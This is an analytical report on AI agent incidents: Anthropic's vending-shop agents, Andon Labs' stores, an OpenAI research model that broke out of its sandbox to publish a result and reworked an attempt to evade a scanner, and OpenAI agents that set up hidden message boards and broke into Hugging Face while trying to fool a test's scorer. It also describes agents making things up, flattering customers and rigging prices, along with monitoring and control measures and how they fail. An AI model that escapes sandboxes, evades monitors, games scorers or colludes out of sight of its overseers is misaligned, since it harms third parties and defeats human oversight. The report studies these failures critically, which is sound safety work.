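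Anthropic counts the fixed procedure among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Once it had to look both up, its prices were higher and its waits longer, but both were more realistic. The procedure probably works because it bases the price on what the supplier charges, which a customer can't change by flattering the agent. Anthropic says the research tools also helped a lot, and compares procedures to an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

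Clothius was also a success. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped, because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

### The chief executive

Anthropic introduced Cash to put pressure on Claudius and stop the giveaways. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half.

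Cash, the shop's chief executive, approved about eight in nine of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund gives up the whole price of an item while a discount gives up only part of it. Suppose the shop had been granting 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $20 a month, at a cost of $400. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would rise to $640. Anthropic doesn't publish the real amounts, but it suggests that the business may have started to make money despite Cash's management.

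Cash was careless in other ways too. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported sales of $2,649.20, and miscalculated the difference by about $64. Some nights, the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines at several companies, describes a worse case. When the firm's staff were slow to process refunds, a chief executive agent wrote about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that such language seems to grow over time as models talk to each other, and that in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently.

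Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night conversations with firmer instructions. It says Cash's judgment was poor partly because both agents used the same model and shared many blind spots. The evaluators in Anthropic's coding harness, by contrast, had a running program to test.

### What customers could still talk the agents into

A product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash looked up suppliers, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and called the idea brilliant. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. The new procedure required the agents to research the price, which they did, but not to check whether the contract was legal.

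Another employee reported shoplifting. Claudius proposed messaging the unknown thieves to demand payment, then offered the employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the offer when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this claim and announced that a human member of staff had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to reverse the decision.

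Some of the agents in Andon Labs' report did even worse. One, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It estimated that it had taken in $40 on orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill. After a customer asked whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

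OpenAI's models had a related fault. GPT-5 described in detail a purchasing tool it did not have, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b named four members of a pricing team that did not exist. Nearly all the deception Andon Labs found involved an agent making something up like this to please a customer.

In these cases a person noticed the problem, usually by reading the chat. Requiring a person to approve purchases prevented the most expensive mistakes. When someone posing as an Andon Labs employee persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, no order went out, because a person had to place it. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking whether a plan was feasible, helped keep it working toward that goal.

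### The newsroom trials

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had grown tired of trying to trick Claudius, so the company let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both the phase one and phase two set-ups in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the machine went bankrupt. The office and newsroom trials together lost over $1,000, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). The entry also mentions illegal offers.

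Anthropic's post does not include a comparison of how the two set-ups handled the same determined customers, although the trial could have shown how much the second improved on the first. The post refers readers to the newspaper for how reporters got free goods.

A later trial went better in this respect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But it lost track of several orders while handling dozens of requests at once, and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Andon Labs may have made its agents harder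 to fool by then, but this one still failed to keep accurate records, which later decisions depend on.

### Why the shop improved

Performance improved between the two phases, but the causes are hard to separate. Discounts, for example, fell after Cash arrived, but Anthropic also credits better instructions and says that customers had begun to tire of asking for them. The models were newer too. Any of these could explain part of the fall, and Anthropic kept changing the set-up without leaving a shop on the old one for comparison. Newer models were probably not enough by themselves, since the Happy Hour agent ran on the same model that phase two began with.

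*AutoVend* (2026), a simulated test with vending machines at several sites, was designed around the problem that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled experiment. Agents traded books on behalf of employees, and Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Trading books is a narrower job than running a shop, but the result gives reason to doubt that written procedures deserve most of the credit in Project Vend.

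The customers were unusual too. Andon Labs saw several attempts to fool the agents on most days at every site, and acknowledges that this made the deployments less realistic. Customers in an ordinary office would probably be easier to deal with. But these customers were playing, and some stepped in to help, as with the onions, which a real fraudster would have no reason to do. The agents also had regular help from Andon Labs, so it is unknown how well Claudius would have done alone. Even with that help, none of the agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025.

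### From a fridge to a shop with a lease

Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that after six months the office shop was running so well that it had become boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. The interview doesn't include the shop's accounts or a human shopkeeper's results to support this. He conceded that the agents do best in simple operations, and that shops and cafés are messier.

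His company's own shop supports this. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco store with a lease of $7,500 a month, where the founders gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000 and two human employees to manage. After five months, $61,186 was left, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which relays reporting by *Time*. If the $37,500 rent for those months came out of the same budget, it would account for nearly all of the loss. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to market Andon Labs. The founders say they want to learn what such agents can and can't do.

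A fixed procedure can also fail. Luna had written a staff handbook, but the handbook dropped out of its working memory, and for months it took no action over an employee who was late to 17 of 23 shifts. After an Andon Labs staff member prompted it to review the handbook, Luna recommended a formal warning. The staff member then said there had already been several conversations about the lateness and asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", and Luna recommended dismissal. Petersson admitted to *Time* that the question was leading. Luna may have changed its recommendation because the earlier conversations were relevant new information, but the logs aren't enough to rule out that it was simply giving the staff member the answer they wanted.

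The newest models have shown nearly the opposite fault in simulation. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language article that draws on TechCrunch, describes a version of Vending-Bench in which models running neighbouring machines competed to earn the most. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. Looking up costs before quoting a price, as Claudius did, would not have prevented this, because every model already knew what the drinks cost.

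## OpenAI's pause of a long-running research model

In 2026, OpenAI had trouble with an internal research model that kept trying when something blocked its way. This was nearly the opposite of the problem in Project Vend, where the agents mostly failed by giving in too easily. OpenAI withdrew the model from its own staff, changed it, and then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which the company published on 20 July, describes the episode.

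The model had first become known for mathematics. On 20 May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, OpenAI announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns n points on a flat surface, and how many pairs of them can be exactly the same distance apart. The four corners of a square, for example, give four such pairs, one for each side. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. For any ε > 0, however small, it should stay below

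n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. A disproof has to show that for some fixed ε, arrangements of ever more points exceed this limit. Mathematicians had not settled the question in 80 years, so most attempts were bound to fail, and a model that gave up easily would have been no use.

OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met the limits of their sandbox. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI doesn't say when the pause happened, how long it lasted or how many people had been using the model. By 20 July, staff had had access again for "several weeks".

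### A result posted to GitHub

One of OpenAI's two main examples comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) explains the rules of the version that counts training steps. Entrants all train the same model on the same data, and change only the training method and its settings to reach a target score in as few steps as possible. OpenAI ran its model on the contest as an internal evaluation. The model found an improvement called PowerCool, a new schedule for shrinking the training adjustments towards the end.

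OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them as a pull request on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox was meant to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and opened the pull request.

A person would probably have resolved this conflict quickly. The contest's instructions are for anyone who enters, while OpenAI's applied to this run and restricted it to Slack. The blocked connection was further evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Even if the model had forgotten the Slack instruction, which OpenAI doesn't claim, that would explain why it first tried GitHub but not why it spent an hour looking for a way out.

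OpenAI closed the pull request quickly but doesn't say how its staff noticed it. Other entrants had already seen the method, and six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the pull request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect had set to work on the contest, used the method in one entry and credited the OpenAI model's discovery. Prime Intellect reported its record of 2,930 steps on 14 May, so OpenAI's model had probably posted the pull request by then. That was about a week before the Erdős announcement and two months before OpenAI explained what had happened.

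Prime Intellect also gives 2,990 steps as the "human baseline" that its agents beat. OpenAI lists a 2,990-step record among those that cite its model, so the human baseline apparently drew partly on an AI's unauthorised upload. The leak did little harm, and the contest benefited. But OpenAI could not take the method back by closing the pull request, and the same would have been true if the model had leaked customer records.

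### Other systems' private solutions

In the other example, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. Other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and the model tried to retrieve them from the servers behind the evaluation. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then reworked it to avoid the scanner. OpenAI doesn't say what the problem was or whether the model obtained the solutions.

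The Indian Express reported that the model did not explicitly mention these attempts, but OpenAI states that the model wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. This matters because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can detect such attempts much more easily if the model writes down what it is doing.

OpenAI uses this example to explain why it stopped relying on safeguards that judge one action at a time. The agent porting the billing program might read a settings file, write a short script, connect to a server and copy a table into its own folder. Programmers routinely do each of these things, but together they are cheating if the table contains the expected answers to the agent's tests.

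Checking single actions still helped, because the scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model could try again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in his reply, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), that a developer should permanently lock out a model that keeps trying to get around a system, as it would a person. A much milder rule, such as ending the session after a second blocked attempt, would also have limited what the model could learn about the scanner, without requiring a monitor that understands the whole run.

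### Persistence as a cause of failure

A persistent model can defeat a safeguard that worked well against its predecessors, even if it is no better at any single attempt. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get past it. A model that gives up after one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. If a model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

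or 63%. If the model also learns from its failures, the chance is higher still. Testing a sandbox with a model that gives up early therefore says little about how the sandbox will hold up over a week.

It is less clear how much the earlier models differed in what they were trying to do. OpenAI writes in general that they would "simply stop", but it writes that in the NanoGPT contest they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" and gave up on the pull request. The second description could mean they looked for a way out and failed. Mowshowitz reads it this way and thinks OpenAI should have been more alarmed. If older models were already searching, their failure was not a sign of good behaviour, and OpenAI should have expected a more capable model to succeed.

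Developers can't fix this by making models give up sooner, because customers complain about that too. Prime Intellect ran two coding agents on the NanoGPT contest for two weeks. Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, kept stopping to ask for direction despite instructions to carry on, which left it idle for about 22 hours in its first run. Prime Intellect calls this stopping the biggest failure it saw. Codex, using GPT-5.5, almost never stopped, but it could spend hours on the same small adjustments. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes models that made up nonsensical excuses for leaving a task unfinished, based mostly on experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

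A developer needs a model that continues after a failed proof but stops at a restriction. This is hard to train because an ordinary failure and a restriction can look alike. A connection may fail because a server is down or because someone has forbidden it, and the model may get much the same error message in both cases. Training that rewards only the finished task does not teach the model to treat them differently.

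OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "persistence on seemingly impossible tasks" among four patterns of behaviour that contributed to a more serious failure, the July break-in. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has not said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was the one that disproved the conjecture.

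### The four changes

Before restoring access, OpenAI made changes to its tests, the model, the monitoring and what users could see.

OpenAI turned the failures it observed into new evaluations. An ordinary safety test might last a few minutes and contain one obvious temptation, whereas OpenAI wanted tests that resembled real runs in length and content. It doesn't describe the new tests, but one based on the NanoGPT case might give a model conflicting instructions about where to publish, block the public site, and measure how often the model stops and asks. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that when the model improved on these evaluations, it also behaved more safely in actual use. This is the most important claim in the post, because a model can easily learn to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

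Second, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, because its models had done this less well than over short ones. After this training, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". Prime Intellect's agents had similarly missed an instruction to keep improving on each new record, which was in their written rules from the start, until a person clarified it. Better memory might not have stopped OpenAI's model from trying to get the private solutions, because the model knew about the scanner and wrote that it was avoiding it.

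OpenAI also built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the run and can resume it if the alarm was false. The user making that decision probably wants the task finished. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger system that also alerts safety and security teams.

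The last change made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. The monitor depends on this because a user who returns to a paused run after two days can't judge the alarm without seeing what led up to it.

### Replaying the old failures

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI went back to a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved. It ran the model in them again with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI describes the ones they missed as low in severity. It gives three examples:

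- The model started a second coding agent with an option that turns off its safety checks, although the task didn't require this.
- After noticing that a resource had disappeared, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user without good reason. It also tried to enter machines belonging to other employees and failed.
- When its commands kept hanging, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

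Two of these could have been worse, but the model failed to get into other employees' machines and its command to stop everything did not run. The rating may fairly describe what happened, but a developer also needs to know what would have happened if the command had worked. On a machine partway through a week-long job, it might have destroyed days of work.

The test has several limits. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, because its output is partly random and staff could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. If it behaves well the second time, the monitor has nothing to catch. The post also gives no counts. If, hypothetically, OpenAI replayed 20 situations, the model misbehaved again in 14, and the monitor caught 12 of those, the catch rate would be 86%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to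 96%.

A larger replay would still have tested only failures that OpenAI already knew about. The company built its safeguards in response to incidents like these, and it doesn't say whether it kept any of the replayed cases out of that work. A good result shows that the monitor would probably catch a similar attempt to reach private solutions, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a kind of misbehaviour nobody at OpenAI has seen. OpenAI also doesn't report in the post how often the monitor stopped harmless runs, although it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

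OpenAI also writes that it has "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since it began restoring access. How reassuring this is depends on the number of runs. If none of n independent runs has a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about

3/n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 300 runs, that is one in 100, and with 30,000 it is one in 10,000. OpenAI doesn't publish n. The statement also covers only what OpenAI observed, so it depends partly on the monitor whose reliability is in question.

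The July statement also concerned only the redeployed model. On the day the post appeared, OpenAI's investigators connected suspicious activity on the company's own systems to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors had not been running on the evaluations involved. This doesn't contradict the statement, but the safeguards described in the post evidently did not cover everything OpenAI was running.

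### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI presents the episode as support for *iterative deployment*, in which a developer gives a model to a limited group, watches for problems and fixes them before widening access. OpenAI argues that no set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do in use, so a developer should find the remaining failures while few people have access to the model and the developer can still pause it.

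OpenAI held this view well before it had long-running models. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's explanation that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, and held back the early model GPT-2 partly for that reason. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks learning from the current one is the way to make the next one safe. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. OpenAI's limited internal use reduces this risk, but one unauthorised upload still reached the public.

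The examples also support OpenAI's argument less directly than the post suggests. The GitHub upload happened during an internal evaluation of the model's ability, and the other case involved servers used for an evaluation. OpenAI's safety tests missed this behaviour, but the company might have found some of it by closely monitoring its ordinary performance tests before giving staff access. If so, the examples support longer and better-monitored testing at least as much as early deployment.

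OpenAI employees defended the pause. In posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, an employee who writes as "roon" called it a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, even though this hurt its own research. Dean Ball, speaking for the company, rejected both alarmism and complacency and called for careful measurement, monitoring, transparency and "an engineering mentality". Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI kept the post off its official account for fear that people would see it as self-promotional hype.

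Mowshowitz praises the pause and the candour of the report, and he accepts monitoring and better memory for instructions as useful extra defences. But he objects that they leave in place the model's underlying disposition to break rules to finish a task when it can, and he argues that models will get better at this as they improve. He thinks iterative development works if it leads a developer to the underlying problem, but that a developer who patches "the marginal issue over and over" is "sitting on a time bomb". One part of his post is titled "The Model Is Still Severely Misaligned And They Seem Cool With This", according to the chapter list of Askwho Casts' audio version.

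He also doubts that developers see a representative sample of the failures. They mostly discover escapes because the model reports that it has finished the task. In OpenAI's examples, the model posted its result on a public website and told a user that it was avoiding a scanner. A model that escaped its sandbox for a reason other than finishing its task might leave no such message, so the developer would have nothing to learn from.

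A LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes the disposition to reinforcement learning as AI companies now practise it, arguing that this training can teach a model to pursue the reward in each separate training example, even by extreme means that its developers never intended. The post suggests giving the model a robust set of values before this training begins. If this explanation is right, a monitor added afterwards does not address the cause, and the same training will keep producing models that need one.

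The instruction training fits Mowshowitz's description least well of OpenAI's four changes, because it addresses a general cause of failure and could help in situations OpenAI has never seen. The monitor is closer to what he criticises, because it is designed for a model that will sometimes try to break the rules. His diagnosis explains the attempt to get the private solutions more convincingly than forgetfulness does, since the model understood the restriction and went around it.

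In August, OpenAI moved somewhat towards Mowshowitz's position when it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and to apply its main alignment methods at more stages. It also paused some training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed these steps but wrote that OpenAI still saw misalignment as "a practical engineering problem".

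Fewer observed incidents would not settle this disagreement, because training against known failures should reduce those failures whether or not the model's disposition has changed. A better test would exclude one kind of incident from both the training and the new evaluations, then check whether it also became rarer. OpenAI's July post does not report such a test.

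## The Hugging Face incident and the warnings before it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had come across related behaviour three times in the seven weeks before. Two long reports on the incident came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the incident from the agents' recorded reasoning and messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

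The test was ExploitGym, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*, by using only a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, without the safeguards it puts on its products, to measure their maximum capabilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

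### Notes left during training

The research model went through RL training in May and June. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone during training, but it let some delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them.

The first warning signs came from impossible tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a way to reach the documents, failed, and left a stray file on an internal service that supplied software to many agents. Four days later, another agent needed a protein data file that it could not reach, and left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, using the service as a message board.

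By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around then, an internal OpenAI team saw both an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team, whom it told or what anyone did about it.

Meanwhile, training was rewarding some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website that had no function for setting the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the model's training runs and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

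### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the service that hosted the message board. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised OpenAI that it did not need to stop the evaluation.

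The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use brought the service down late on 4 July. After a new alert on 5 July, responders found an account the agents had created and other evidence that the agents controlled the service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. It also reported the vulnerability to the software's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

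The rebuild repaired the damaged service quickly and thoroughly, and it erased the messages on the board. But the research model had been in training while agents were using the board, and its agents soon set up another. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents reached the internet about three hours later and had a new board by the following afternoon.

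### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 used the main message board. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 per agent.

These agents developed a rough hierarchy on their own, whereas Cursor's engineers had needed several attempts to design one for their swarm. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also made rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans, but the rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. After one agent accidentally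 impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the group. Coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left, or no longer expected to pass, and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their runs. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because it also distracted agents, and the group had not achieved its main goal by 13 July.

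On 10 July, an agent obtained access to Hugging Face users' accounts and shared it on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private information, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

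At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. If the earlier stop was an accident, luck helped limit the attack.

### Two companies investigating one incident

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

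OpenAI's investigation started from a different event. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its security monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. More than four and a half hours after the alert, an agent was still able to create an administrator account.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. Within days, it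 had stopped training the research model.

OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the break-in a week after it ended. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had not gone on to attack it too, or if Hugging Face had not traced the intrusion so well.

### What the agents were trying to find out

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Early coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), had described a plot to steal the test answers.

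Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the ExploitGym paper, which they had read, led them to expect a second check, in which a model would read each trajectory to see whether the agent had obtained its flag through the specified weakness. No honest trajectory could pass this check on an impossible task, so the agents put most of their effort into ways of fooling it. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show how the check worked.

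The agents attacked another company largely to learn about such a check, but OpenAI had never switched one on. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence on motive comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' trajectories. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or trajectories for about 30%. A model classified the reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. The two motives also overlap, since a record of a successful run might reveal both the solution and how it was scored. The evidence reasonably supports the finding that the scorer mattered most, but the agents were also interested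 in answers.

OpenAI still describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but these agents already had the solutions. A developer who accepts that description will try to prevent similar incidents by hiding solutions better, which doesn't address agents that already have them. Training a model to report an impossible task would help whether or not the agents were looking for solutions.

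Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued, giving the reason as "task impossible, peers doing it." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the board for consent. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The third agent accepted the veto, although the account it would have used came from a system the agents had broken into.

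Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI could easily remove the second obstacle by telling every agent how to contact staff, although there is no evidence in the trajectories that many would have done so.

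### Why nobody stopped the evaluation

OpenAI does not say what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June. Because ExploitGym is a hacking test, responders who traced an alert to it may have thought that this explained the alert. They had identified the source correctly, but agents in the test were meant to attack particular target programs, and these agents were moving through OpenAI's own network.

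On 5 July, responders treated the agents' takeover of a service as a security flaw to repair. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication, although the internal team had seen the board in May and the responders had identified it on 27 June. If the leaders had known about those observations, they might have recognised a pattern of behaviour that would continue after the repair.

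The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a network security monitoring tool. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research workloads such as this one. The agents often stated explicitly in their reasoning what they were doing, but no monitor was reading it. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work because they would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only read the reasoning and alerted staff would not have done so.

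OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the alert of 27 June also reached people, and they let the evaluation continue. A new rule for responding to pages may therefore matter as much as the monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have called for a pause.

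OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can decide to stop a run. It says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the existing categories of safety and security incidents. That plausibly explains what went wrong between the teams, since a security responder might see notes sent between agents as just a curiosity, and an alignment researcher might never hear about a network alert.

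Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. The second headline goes further than OpenAI's own statement that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have avoided the outage, but it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did halt the evaluations after the outage and repair the service, but when it restarted, the agents were on the internet again within hours. To prevent the break-in, somebody would also have had to work out why the agents kept looking for a way out.

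### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI divides its lessons between alignment and security. The alignment lessons cover reward hacking, persistence and communication between agents. The reward hacking includes a learned habit of exploring the surrounding systems when the expected tools don't work. OpenAI traces the message boards to training with an authorised collaboration tool. It believes the models learned in that training that working with other agents helps, and then did so where nobody had given them the tool.

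The security lessons concern the sandbox and the surrounding network. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared services that did. The safeguards were not independent enough, so the failure of one could expose others. OpenAI adds that defenders can no longer assume attackers have human limits on attention and coordination, because a group of agents can try many routes at once and share every discovery.

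The events of early July suggest that neither set of causes was enough on its own. OpenAI closed the hole it had found, and agents trained to keep looking found another. But if the sandbox had contained the agents, they would have spent the week trying to cheat on a test without harming anyone outside.

The incident was far more serious than anything OpenAI had seen before, and the company calls it an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and agents' messages that drew other agents in. But each of these conditions was common on its own. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence, and several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, two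 months before the incident.

OpenAI also reports that in preliminary tests, the harness and instructions from its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but it raises the question of why OpenAI gave its most persistent research model only light, generic instructions when better ones might have taken little effort.

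### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers and received the contents of the main board and about 1,300 trajectories with the original reasoning.

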